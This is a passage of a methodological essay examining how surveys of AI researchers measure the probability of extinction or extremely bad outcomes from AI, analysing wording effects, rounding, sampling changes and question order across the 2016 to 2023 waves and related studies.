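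Grace and colleagues note that the answers to the extinction questions are close to those for "extremely bad" outcomes, and suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined may have been extinction or similar disempowerment. The medians are close, but the mean probability of extinction or disempowerment is almost twice that of "extremely bad" outcomes, the category that is supposed to contain them. This makes it hard to work out from the answers what the category contains. Researchers could measure how much of the probability is for literal extinction by giving a random part of the sample a version of the question without the disempowerment clause, but AI Impacts has not published a survey that does this.

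The vague phrase could also distort a trend. If news about chatbots and jobs led more respondents to read "disempowerment" as economic powerlessness, the average probability could rise even if nobody thought extinction had become more likely.

### Five per cent or one in fifteen million

The largest known wording effect on a question of this kind comes from an experiment outside the AI Impacts surveys. Ezra Karger and colleagues included it in a 2023 report on a tournament in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute introduced the report in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the experiment soon came up in the comments on that post.

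The participants were members of the public with college degrees. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Others saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, or about 0.000007%. Yarrow (2025) points out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the two medians differ by a factor of 750,000. Accounts differ on what people were estimating. Yarrow describes it as human extinction by 2100 and names no cause, while Grace and colleagues describe it as existential risk from AI.

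The experiment changed both the answer format and the examples, so it can't show which one mattered. One commenter on the announcement expected the format to matter by itself, because people meet odds in lotteries and percentages in elections. Another thought the examples mattered most and proposed a test that would swap them. Some people would answer in percentages after seeing rare events like the lightning strike, and others would answer in odds after seeing common ones like a coin flip or a roll of a die. If the answers followed the examples, the format would not explain the difference.

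An employee of the institute wrote in the same discussion that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's experts, most of whom already had views on the subject, and among forecasters used to working with probabilities. A commenter agreed but replied that the original effect was almost six orders of magnitude, so a smaller one could still be a factor of a thousand.

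AI Impacts' respondents know more mathematics than most college graduates, but the argument about existing views applies less well to them. In 2023, only 10.3% said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. And despite their mathematical training, their date for HLMI differed by 17 years depending on whether they were asked to name years or probabilities.

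Grace's FAQ gives four reasons for doubting that a respondent who writes 5% really means something tiny.

One objection is that rounding would not produce an answer of 5%. Someone whose true guess was 0.0001% and who felt they ought to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1. This is a good reply to the idea that people are rounding, but the college graduates who answered in percentages could also have entered 0 or 1, and their median was still 5%. Unless they happened to be far more worried than the people who answered in odds, this suggests that something other than rounding raised their answers. They may have had no number in mind until the question suggested a range.

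Grace also points to the higher answers. Many people gave answers such as 10% or 50%, and if 5% really means less than 1%, those answers need explaining too. It would be strange if all these people were confused, or if the true distribution had many answers above 10% but few around 5%.

The published figures allow a partial check. On the general extinction question in 2023, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 points, so the top quarter of respondents must have answered at least 19%. If those high answers are sincere, the mean would be at least a quarter of 19%, or nearly 5%, even if everyone else meant zero. The median is more vulnerable because 53% of people answered below 10%. If all of them meant something tiny, it would drop to almost nothing, even if everyone else meant what they wrote. On the loss-of-control question, only 49% answered below 10%, so the median would stay at 10%.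 A distribution with two humps would have a precedent in the answers about full automation of labor for 2080 and 2100.

Grace also points out, fairly, that only one study has found the effect, as far as Grace knows, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. A list of freak accidents may lower answers just as a scale from 0 to 100 raises them. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions where the true answer is between 20% and 80%. But if nobody knows which format is better, that isn't a reason to trust percentages either.

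The last reply is that if better prompting lowered people's estimates permanently, those who had thought hard about AI risk should give lower numbers, since they would have come across other rare events along the way. In 2023, however, the median on the extinction questions was 9% among people who had thought about the subject a lot or a great deal, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little or very little. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is weak because people may think about a risk when it already worries them. Someone who decides early that the chance is one in a million also has little reason to keep thinking about it.

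One table in their paper can't be right as printed. It reports that 71% of those who had thought more gave "extremely bad" a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less, which makes the pattern look much stronger. But another table in the same appendix gives a median of 5% for both groups, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%.

A member of the institute who replied to Yarrow objected to calling the experiment a framing effect. They said framing is mainly about how a question is phrased, and the problem here is how to measure very small probabilities. Either way, the problem affects comparisons between surveys. AI Impacts has asked for percentages in every wave, so if that format inflates answers by a steady amount, the inflation would not affect the trend across those waves. It would still distort a comparison with a survey that collects its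 answers in another way.

### A Harvard audience answers an altered question

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is a recent example. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In March 2026 he gave a talk about the book at Harvard, followed by a conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 completed a short survey both before and after the event.

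The survey used AI Impacts' general extinction question with two changes. Respondents were told to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", and they chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%", instead of writing in a number. Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

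Kestin and Soares say that the tenfold difference between the surveys probably reflects who chose to come, how the audience differs from AI researchers, the added assumption, the ranges, and the two and a half years between the surveys, during which AI improved a great deal. They can't say how much each contributed, because all of them changed together.

The added assumption alone could change answers a lot. A respondent might put the risk at 30% if nobody restrains the AI companies and 2% if governments step in, and think the two cases equally likely. That respondent should answer 16% in the AI Impacts survey and 30% in the Harvard one.

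The answer ranges also affect the results. For their calculations, Kestin and Soares replaced each range with its midpoint, so "under 5%" became 2.5% and "5–20%" became 12.5%. If AI Impacts had collected its 2023 answers this way, everyone who wrote exactly 5% would have been in the second range, and the median would have risen from 5% to 12.5% with no change in anyone's opinion. An answer of one in 15 million would have counted as 2.5%. The choices may also have influenced respondents. Five of the seven ranges are above 20%, and the middle one is labeled "roughly a coin flip", which could suggest to an undecided person that 50% is a moderate view.

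Even so, these changes are unlikely to explain most of a jump from 5% to 50%. Attendance was voluntary, the book's title was publicly known, and 93% of the matched participants already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By comparison, 70% of American voters agreed in a 2023 poll that used the same wording.

The study's before-and-after comparison of its audience is more reliable. The same 89 people answered the same question twice, a little over an hour apart, and their mean answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their answers and six lowered theirs. The wording and the makeup of the group can't explain the rise, although Kestin and Soares note that people who have just sat through a talk about the danger may feel some pressure to give a higher number.

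## From 5% to 2% and back: the surveys of 2016, 2019 and 2022

The median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5% in the 2016 survey of researchers, 2% in 2019 and 5% in 2022. Unlike the Harvard survey, which asked the same people one question twice, these three surveys had mostly different respondents. Most of those in 2019 also saw a different definition of human-level AI. The changes in the median may therefore not mean that researchers grew calmer and then became worried again.

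| Outcome | Median 2016 | Median 2019 | Median 2022 | Mean 2016 | Mean 2019 | Mean 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% | 10% | 27% | – | 24% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% | 20% | 30% | – | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% | 15% | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 10% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 2% | 5% | 9% | 7% | 14% |

The 2019 means leave 59% for the two good outcomes together, compared with 57% in 2016 and 50% in 2022.

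Neither team treats the 2% as a sign that researchers changed their minds. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the 2019 survey, describe its answers about impact as consistent with those from 2016. AI Impacts mentions the 2% only in brackets, as the answer to "a similar but non-identical question", and warns that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with its own.

Both the mean and the median for "extremely bad" fell between 2016 and 2019. They can look like they rose in a footnote to the 2019 paper, which lists that year's means next to the 2016 medians. For "extremely bad", the 2019 mean is 7% and the 2016 median is 5%.

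### How rounding moves a median

Suppose five researchers each have a private estimate of the risk, but report whichever of 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50% is nearest.

| | Private estimates (%) | Answers (%) | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.3, 1, 3.2, 8, 20 | 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 | 5% | 7.2% |
| One person slightly calmer | 0.3, 1, 2.8, 8, 20 | 0, 1, 1, 10, 20 | 1% | 6.4% |
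| Everyone twice as worried as at the start | 0.6, 2, 6.4, 16, 40 | 1, 1, 5, 20, 50 | 5% | 15.4% |

The median drops from 5% to 1% when the middle researcher's estimate falls from 3.2% to 2.8%, but stays at 5% when everyone's estimate doubles. The mean reflects both changes better, since it falls slightly in the first case and roughly doubles in the second, although a few very high answers can distort it. In the real surveys, the median for "extremely bad" was the same in 2016 and 2022, while the mean rose by five points.

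The fall in the median from 5% to 2% may reflect only a small shift in answers. If few people answer 2%, 3% or 4%, the median can be 2% only if slightly less than half of the sample answers 5% or more. In 2016, at least half did. We can't tell from the medians whether that share fell by one point or by fifteen. With about 350 answers in 2016 and 373 in 2019, the difference between two shares near one half has a standard error of 3.7 points, so even a fall of five or six points could be due to chance.

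Respondents may have rounded less in 2019, though. Three of that year's five medians (27%, 16% and 2%) are not multiples of five, while all ten medians from 2016 and 2022 are. One possible reason is that respondents entered their answers differently. Zhang and colleagues used sliders for some of the survey's questions on ethics and governance, and for the impact question the software required the five probabilities to add up to 100%. If respondents used sliders here too, some who would have typed 5 may have stopped at 2 or 3. The middle researcher in the example typed 5% at the start but thought 3.2%, so a slider could have lowered the median to about 3% without anyone changing their opinion.

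### Three questionnaires

The five outcomes and the question that introduces them were essentially the same each time. Most of what surrounded them was different in 2019.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | AI Impacts and collaborators | Zhang and colleagues, including two of the 2016 authors | AI Impacts |
| Tasks machines must do | Every task | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | Every task |
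| Standard they must meet | Better and more cheaply than human workers | Better than the median person paid to do the task in 2019 | Better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Other topics | Timing, an intelligence explosion, safety research | Timing, governance, military work, migration | Almost the same as in 2016 |
| Answers to the impact question | About 350 | 373 | 559 |
| Payment | A reward, amount not stated | A lottery for $250 gift cards | Not stated |

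The 2019 column describes what the newly invited authors saw. People who had taken part in 2016 got the old definition again, and the 373 answers combine both groups.

The new definition is easier to meet. Machines can fail at almost a tenth of the tasks and still meet it. The tasks come from O*NET, a database of what people do in existing occupations, so they don't include anything nobody is paid to do. Machines only have to beat the median worker, and they don't have to be cheaper.

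A definition with a lower bar could plausibly make disaster seem less likely. If people still do some jobs better than machines, they keep some bargaining power, and a machine slightly better than the median chemist is less alarming than one that beats every chemist. But such machines should also be less able to transform the world for the better, and the median for "extremely good" stayed at 20%. So the definition doesn't fully explain the change unless it affects estimates of bad outcomes more than estimates of good ones.

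It is unclear from the timing answers how closely people read the definition. An easier target should have produced an earlier date, but the new authors' date was two years later than the one from 2016. Perhaps respondents paid little attention to the details, or perhaps the easier target did bring the date forward but a real shift towards later dates outweighed the effect. The repeat respondents' answers weakly support the second explanation, since they kept the old definition and their date moved 14 years later.

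Earlier questions in the surveys may also have affected the answers. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked first about timing, then about an intelligence explosion (very rapid improvement in AI once machines can do AI research), and then about long-run impact. Someone who has just estimated the chance of an explosion may find extreme outcomes easier to imagine. The 2019 survey appears to have had no questions about an explosion. It asked instead about subjects such as trust in technology companies, autonomous weapons and the countries that researchers might move to (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021, *Skilled and Mobile*). Like the definition, this difference should have affected the probabilities given to both "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes.

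### The people who answered twice

The 352 people recontacted from 2016 account for most of the gap between the two published counts of people contacted. Together with the 2,652 authors from the 2018 conferences, they make 3,004, which is 26 fewer than the 3,030 reported in the ethics and migration papers. Overlap between the groups can't explain the shortfall, because counting someone only once would lower the total. The team may also have written to people who had answered only part of the 2016 survey, since one of its tables covers 472 people who completed at least some of it.

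The papers also disagree about who the 524 respondents were. The forecasting paper presents them all as authors from 2018 and counts 84 repeat respondents separately, whereas the summary of Zhang and colleagues' ethics paper includes the repeat respondents in the 524. The second version is more likely, because a table in the forecasting paper that covers everyone contacted in 2019 also lists 524 respondents. In that case, only about 440 of the 2,652 new authors answered, a response rate of 17% instead of the reported 20%.

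When the same people answer both surveys, a difference between the two averages can't come from newcomers to the field. Their answers also show how much individuals change their minds. With two fresh samples, an average that stays at 9% could mean that nobody changed their mind, or that half the field became more worried and the other half less. And because the team still has the first answers of those who drop out, it can check whether the people who came back had answered differently from them the first time. But repeat respondents don't represent anyone who has joined the field since the first survey.

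About three quarters of the 2016 respondents did not answer again. The clearest difference between them and those who returned was where they had studied. Of those who dropped out, 29% had an undergraduate degree from Asia, compared with 14% of those who returned. The two groups were similar in citation counts, gender and the year they started their PhDs. The loss matters most for forecasts of timing, because in 2016 the respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 44 years earlier than those who had studied in North America.

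To compare views on impact, Zhang and colleagues combine each person's five probabilities into one score. "Extremely good" counts as 2, "on balance good" as 1, neutral as 0, "on balance bad" as −1 and "extremely bad" as −2. Someone who answers 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, from best to worst, scores 0.40 + 0.30 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.45. The team could compare the scores of 68 people who answered in both years.

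| Comparison | Definition used in 2019 | 2016 score | 2019 score | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 68 repeat respondents | Old | 0.48 | 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Everyone in 2016 with everyone in 2019 | Mostly new | 0.52 | 0.61 | +0.09 | 0.05 |
| Everyone in 2016 with the new authors in 2019 | New | 0.52 | 0.63 | +0.12 | 0.06 |

The last row combines figures from two of the team's regressions. The repeat respondents were fairly typical in 2016, scoring 0.48 against 0.52 for the whole sample, and their average had hardly changed by 2019. All the apparent gain in optimism came from the new authors, who also received the new definition. Their score was 2.1 standard errors above the 2016 score, a gap that chance would produce about one time in 25.

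Zhang and colleagues report no significant change since 2016, but their test pools the new authors with the repeat respondents. They justify the pooling by noting that scores under the two definitions did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence that the definition made no difference. The scores differed by 0.15, more than the change since 2016, with a standard error of 0.10. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the definition, because everyone who saw the old one had published by 2015 and had taken the survey before.

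The repeat respondents' answers don't prove that opinion stayed the same, either. Given the standard error, their true change could be between about −0.19 and +0.18, a range that includes the 0.12 rise among the new authors. The score is also not very sensitive to changes in fear of catastrophe. If every respondent had moved three percentage points of probability from "extremely bad" to neutral, enough to turn a 5% into a 2%, the score would have risen by only 0.06.

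The average stayed steady, but individual answers changed a lot. The standard deviation of the individual changes was about 0.76 (the standard error multiplied by the square root of 68). A change of that size is like moving 19 percentage points of probability from the worst outcome to the best. Some respondents must have changed their minds in three years, but some of the change is probably noise, since people without a settled view may give a different number each time they are asked.

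The repeat respondents' timing answers are just as hard to summarize, because they moved in opposite directions depending on the question format. Twenty-seven people answered in years both times, and their median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 47 years to 40, which moves the date from 2063 to 2059. Another 22 gave probabilities, and their median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. Much of the 14-year delay for the whole group therefore comes from the people who gave probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues tested the two formats separately, they found a significant change only in the probability answers.

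In 2022, AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey to form a matched panel. It gave them the questions they had answered before and added some to match the 2019 survey. If the added questions included the 2019 definition, comparing the same people's answers under both definitions would show how much the definition affects them. AI Impacts' page of 2022 results includes no figures from the panel.

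### Less hope or more fear

From 2016 to 2022, the median probability that researchers gave to an "extremely good" outcome halved, while the median for "extremely bad" did not change. This suggests that researchers became less hopeful but not more afraid. The means suggest nearly the opposite, since "extremely good" fell by only three percentage points and "extremely bad" rose by five.

Rounding can reconcile the two. If most people near the middle of the sample write either 10 or 20, a small shift in opinion can halve the median for "extremely good". Many people could also raise their answer for "extremely bad" from 10 to 20 or 30 without changing the median, because 10 was already above it.

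Grace and colleagues cite the halved median as evidence that researchers were somewhat less optimistic than in 2016, but the means are better evidence. The score calculated from the means fell from 0.52 in 2016 to about 0.29 in 2022. If the 2022 answers were about as spread out as those from 2016, the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.05, so the fall is far too large to be due to chance. The definition and the five outcomes were the same in both years, so the main changes that complicate the 2019 comparison don't affect this one.

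Respondents in 2022 were therefore less optimistic than those in 2016. Individual researchers had not necessarily changed their minds, since the conferences had grown several times over and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond.

The dip in 2019 could mean that researchers were slightly calmer, but it could equally come from the lower bar, a different way of entering answers, more optimistic newcomers, or a few answers falling on the other side of a rounding boundary. Researchers' fears need not have more than halved by 2019 and then more than doubled by 2022. The mean did double between those two surveys, from 7% to 14%, which is too large a rise to be explained by rounding. But the definition changed back at the same time, so the five-point rise in the mean since 2016 is a safer estimate of how much more worried respondents had become.

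## The 2022 and 2023 surveys: fewer researchers gave disaster at least 10%

Between the surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023, the share of respondents who gave an "extremely bad" long-run outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The mean probability fell from 14% to 9%, back to its 2016 level.

Researchers' concern fell at an odd time. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and there were two widely signed public letters, one calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and the other for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Over the same fourteen months, the survey's forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Grace and colleagues report the fall without explaining it. They write that the mean probability of extreme outcomes, good or bad, "has fallen slightly". That fits "extremely good", whose mean fell by one point, but the mean for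 "extremely bad" fell by more than a third.

### Too large for chance

The long-run question had 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. The standard errors of the two shares are

√(0.48 × 0.52 / 559) = 2.1 points

√(0.38 × 0.62 / 2,704) = 0.9 points

and the standard error of the difference is √(2.1² + 0.9²) = 2.3 points. The ten-point fall is 4.3 times as large. If nothing but luck separated the two waves, a gap this big in either direction would turn up less than one time in 30,000.

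Chance is also a poor explanation for the 5-point fall in the mean. If the answers were as spread out as those to the general extinction question, which had a standard deviation of about 22 points, the standard error of the difference would be about 1 point.

The results that AI Impacts published for 2022 and AI Impacts published for 2023 show where the probability went.

| Outcome | Mean 2022 | Mean 2023 | Median 2022 | Median 2023 |
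|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 23% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 26% | 29% | 20% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 18% | 21% | 15% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 17% | 18% | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 14% | 9% | 5% | 5% |

The mean probability of all three middle outcomes rose. The average optimism score, on the same scale from −2 to 2, rose from 0.29 in 2022 to 0.39 in 2023, well below the 0.52 of 2016. Respondents in 2023 gave disaster the same mean probability as respondents in 2016 had, but they were less hopeful about the other outcomes.

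Fewer researchers answered 10% or more in 2023, and those who did gave lower numbers on average. If everyone who answered below 10% averaged 2% in both years, the others must have averaged about 27% in 2022 and about 20% in 2023. If the others had still averaged 27% in 2023, the overall mean would have fallen only to about 11.5%. Grace and colleagues note in their preprint of the 2023 results that one respondent in ten put the chance of the worst outcome at 25% or more.

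### The extinction questions barely moved

Some of the same people also answered a direct question about extinction, and their answers show a different pattern. The preprint gives the figures for the two versions of that question that AI Impacts used in both years.

| Question | 2022: mean (standard deviation), answers | 2023: mean (standard deviation), answers | Change | 95% interval for the change |
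|---|---|---|---|---|
| General extinction | 15.7% (22.1), 149 | 16.2% (23), 1,321 | +0.5 | −3.3 to +4.3 |
| Loss of control | 20.5% (26.2), 162 | 19.4% (26), 661 | −1.1 | −5.6 to +3.4 |

The medians did not change for either version, and neither did the width of the range that holds the middle half of the answers.

With only 149 answers in 2022, the general question is a blunt instrument. The standard error of the change in its mean is

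√(22.1²/149 + 23²/1,321) = 1.9 points

and nearly all of that comes from the first term. If AI Impacts had surveyed a million people in 2023, the standard error would still have been 1.8. A team planning this comparison in advance could expect to detect a true change four times out of five only if the change was at least 5.4 points, or a third of the 2022 mean. The question could easily have missed a real fall of two or three points.

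A fall as large as the one on the long-run question is unlikely. The general question's mean rose by about half a point, so if the true change were a five-point fall, the estimate would be off by 5.5 points, or nearly three standard errors. Pooling this question with the loss-of-control version, and giving more weight to the more precise one, strengthens the evidence. The pooled change is −0.2 points, with a 95% interval of about −3 to +3.

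The long-run mean fell by nearly 5 points more than the pooled extinction means, which looked steady, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If the true changes were the same, a gap that large, about 2.7 standard errors, would occur roughly one time in a hundred. This calculation probably overstates the role of chance, because it treats the two sets of answers as independent. They come from overlapping groups of people, who presumably tend to be worried on both questions or on neither.

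This mismatch is the most useful clue about why the share fell. If researchers had become much less afraid of AI, or if the new sampling frame had brought in calmer people, answers to both kinds of question should have fallen. A commenter on AI Impacts' post announcing the 2023 results argued that nonresponse interferes less with tracking views over time than with measuring their level. That holds only if the bias stays steady, and AI Impacts changed several things about recruitment in 2023, including offering everyone $50. But a large change in who replied should have affected the extinction answers too.

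Changes in belief alone don't plausibly explain the mismatch. The long-run question assumes that HLMI arrives and the extinction questions do not, so beliefs alone could produce the mismatch only if researchers came to think HLMI more likely but less dangerous, and the two changes cancelled out in the extinction answers. To offset a fall from 14% to 9%, the probability of HLMI ever arriving would have to grow by more than half, for example from 60% to 93%. Anyone who already put it at 90% in 2022 could have raised it by at most 10 percentage points.

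Answers to other questions about risk didn't show researchers losing interest either. The share who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more was 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The share who thought other people's concerns about AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings fell from 59% to 55%, so respondents were slightly less dismissive.

The survey also quotes an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly capable system will give people exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. In 2022, 58% of respondents thought this pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, compared with 54% in 2023. The share who chose the top category fell from 21% to 13%, and the share who saw no problem or only an unimportant one fell from 18% to 14%, so more answers fell between these extremes. That could happen if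 the payment brought in people with weaker views, but researchers do not seem to have stopped worrying.

### From two venues to six

The two surveys differed most visibly in whom AI Impacts invited. In 2022 it invited a random half of the authors who published at NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it invited every author it could reach from six venues.

Going from half the authors to all of them doesn't bias the comparison, because a random half has the same mix of opinions as the whole, apart from sampling error, which the standard errors above already cover. Adding venues could bias it, since AAAI and IJCAI cover a wider range of AI than the machine learning conferences do, and people who work on planning or logic may have different expectations about the future from people who train large neural networks.

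Grace and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the comparison less meaningful. They respond that the 2023 participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the total, "appeared to have very similar opinions to the full sample". The preprint includes the qualification "where we checked", which the journal version drops.

An appendix table in the journal version compares forecasts from researchers who had published at the two original venues with forecasts from those who had published only at the new ones. The comparison uses the date by which each group gave a milestone a 50% chance, for 38 milestones: HLMI, full automation of labor, four occupations and 32 tasks. The groups differ by less than a year on 35 of them. The exceptions are full automation of labor (6.3 years), playing all Atari games better than a professional tester (4.5 years) and telephone banking (1.3 years).

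The table therefore supports the timing comparison, but it doesn't cover the long-run question, the extinction questions or the priority of safety research, and it gives no standard errors. Groups that agree about dates may still disagree about danger. The reverse happened in 2023, when respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, but their median for "extremely bad" was the same 5%.

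The 58% is 1,895 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, but 492 of the 3,270 answered nothing, so the proportion among actual respondents may be a little different. Comparing a group with a full sample that contains it also makes any difference between the group and everyone else look smaller. If authors from the original venues were ten points more worried than authors from the new ones, they would be only about four points more worried than the full sample.

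Still, some arithmetic shows how different the new authors would have to be. Suppose nobody at the two original venues had changed their mind, so that 48% of those authors still gave disaster at least 10%. For the overall share to come out at 38%, the share x among the other authors must satisfy

0.58 × 48% + 0.42 × x = 38%

which gives x = 24%, half the rate at the original venues. The mean is more demanding. If authors from the original venues still averaged 14%, the others would have to average about 2% to bring the total down to 9%. Almost nobody at ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI or JMLR could have been seriously worried, although these same people gave nearly the same dates for HLMI as everyone else. New venues might account for a point or two of the fall, but they are a very poor explanation for all of it.

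AI Impacts could replace this calculation with a direct comparison by publishing the long-run answers separately for the two groups. Each group has more than a thousand people, so a ten-point difference would be obvious.

### Newcomers

Restricting the 2023 sample to NeurIPS and ICML would still not give the same population as in 2022. Each survey sampled people who had published the year before, so those who published nothing that year dropped out and first-time authors came in. In a growing field, newcomers can quickly become the majority.

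Imagine a conference with 1,000 authors, 48% of whom give disaster at least 10%. The next year it has 1,300 authors. Five hundred of them are returning, still at 48%, and 800 are new, at 32%. The share for the whole conference is then

(500 × 48% + 800 × 32%) / 1,300 = 38%

which is the fall that AI Impacts observed, without a single person changing their mind.

For this to have happened, newcomers must be less worried than established researchers. The 2023 results weakly suggest the opposite. Among all respondents, 57.8% gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance. The figure was 54.4% among those with five or more years in their current area, 51.4% among those with ten or more, and 48% among those with twenty or more. The median respondent had spent five years in the area, so the figure for those with less experience must have been about 61%.

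This pattern may be unreliable because the groups overlap and the time-in-field figures probably come from a small random part of the sample. It disappears when people are sorted by when they began their PhDs. Of those who started by 2018, 58.8% gave disaster at least 5%, compared with 58.5% of those who started by 2013. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority makes little difference. If so, changes in the mix of junior and senior researchers can't have moved the results much.

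The fall also can't be due to people who took up machine learning because of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey drew its sample from researchers who published in 2022, and ChatGPT came out at the end of that year.

Comparing only the people who answered both surveys would show whether they lowered their estimates, without the effect of turnover among respondents. In 2023, AI Impacts invited every NeurIPS and ICML author it could reach, so it must have written again to many of the 738 people who had answered in 2022. If it kept the addresses, it could match the answers of those who responded both times. Nobody outside the team can do this, because the public data are anonymous.

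### A worked example with regions

Newcomers can also change the mix of backgrounds in a sample. On the extinction questions in 2023, the median was 10% among people who were undergraduates in Asia and 5% among those who were undergraduates in Europe or North America. That difference looks large, but adding a few more people who studied in Asia would not necessarily change the overall results much.

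Regional medians can't be averaged to get the overall median, so this example uses shares. Suppose 55% of respondents educated in Asia gave a probability of 10% or more, compared with 42% of everyone else. These figures are invented but consistent with the regional medians. Among the 2023 respondents who forecast when HLMI would arrive and reported the region where they studied, 39% had studied in Asia. With that mix, the overall share would be 47%, which matches the actual result for the general extinction question.

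| Share who studied in Asia | Share answering 10% or more | Likely median |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 47% | 5% |
| 50% | 48.5% | 5% |
| 70% | 51% | 10% |

In the last row, the median has doubled even though opinions within each region haven't changed. But the share has risen by only four points, although the proportion educated in Asia has risen by 31 points.

A change in who responded shifts the overall share by the change in a group's proportion of the sample multiplied by the gap between that group and the rest. Here that is 0.31 × 13 points, or about 4 points. To produce a ten-point fall, a group 25 points less likely than the rest to give disaster at least 10% would have to grow by 40% of the whole sample. Few of the groups that Grace and colleagues compare differ by close to 25 points.

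Where researchers studied is an especially weak explanation for the change on the long-run question. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% among people who had studied in Asia, in North America and everywhere else. If the 2023 venues did bring in more researchers educated in Asia, this probably raised the extinction answers slightly. That could have hidden a small real fall, but not one close to five points.

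### What respondents had just read

A change of context could affect answers to one question but not another, and the biggest known change in question order comes right before the long-run question.

Part 1 of AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire was about timing, part 2 about an intelligence explosion and part 3 about long-run impact. The extinction questions came after part 6, on safety, and just before the final part, on the respondent's background. AI Impacts did not ask respondents to rate more ordinary harms in this questionnaire.

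In 2023 the long-run question was still third and the extinction question still came near the end. But according to AI Impacts' FAQ, half of the respondents now rated other risks before the survey first mentioned extinction. These 1,345 people rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The list begins with deepfakes, manipulation of public opinion and authoritarian control. Grace calls them "everyday risks", though the list also includes engineered viruses and a powerful AI system whose badly set goals cause a catastrophe.

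Rating that list could lower the answers to the next question. Someone who has just spent several minutes on misinformation and inequality may think of those when asked what could go wrong, and put the probability under "on balance bad". The median for that outcome did rise, from 10% to 15%. But the list could also raise the answers, because someone who had never thought about AI and engineered viruses may take extreme outcomes more seriously after being asked about them.

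The other change is that a smaller share of respondents answered questions about an intelligence explosion. In 2022, 738 respondents gave 1,096 answers to the three questions on the subject, or about 1.5 each. In 2023, 2,778 respondents gave 879 answers, or about 0.3 each. At most about a third of the 2023 sample could therefore have answered one of these questions before reaching the long-run question, wherever they appeared in the survey. If thinking about an explosion makes extreme outcomes easier to imagine, this affected a smaller share of respondents in 2023.

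The explosion questions can't fully explain the high figure in 2022, because they also came before the long-run question in 2016, when the mean was 9%. But if the new order did lower the 2023 answers, researchers would have become more worried between 2016 and 2022 and stayed that way, and the change in order would explain the apparent return to 9%. The steady answers about extinction fit this account well.

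Anyone could test part of it using the anonymized answers, which AI Impacts has published. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a LessWrong post about Adamczewski's reanalysis, points readers to open-source code for working with them. A random subset of respondents rated the eleven scenarios, so the test only requires comparing their answers to the long-run question with the other respondents' answers.

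The standard error of the difference between the two shares giving at least 10% would be about 1.9 points, so the test could detect even a modest effect. To explain the fall, the effect would have to be large. Only half of the sample rated the scenarios, so a ten-point drop in the overall share requires a twenty-point drop in that half, which is more than ten standard errors. For example, the share could be 48% among those who did not rate the scenarios and 28% among those who did. Comparing people who answered an explosion question with people who did not would be nearly as precise. Grace and colleagues report neither comparison in the journal paper.

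If neither comparison showed a difference, that would rule out the two most obvious context effects but not every effect of the new questionnaire. A change that all respondents saw would not produce a difference between groups within 2023. To detect its effect, AI Impacts would have to give a randomly chosen part of a new sample the questions in their 2022 order.

### The missing fourth wave

The results of the 2024 survey have not appeared yet. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked the Effective Altruism Forum for results more recent than the 2023 figures. Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. They were still not out when Grace wrote the FAQ, after the journal published the 2023 paper in October 2025.

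A 2024 share near 38% on the long-run question would suggest that the 2023 result was not a fluke. It would not show that researchers had become less worried since 2022, because the same venues and question order could have lowered the share in both 2023 and 2024. A share near 48% would be more informative if AI Impacts kept the 2023 method, because neither the venues nor the question order could then explain the rise.

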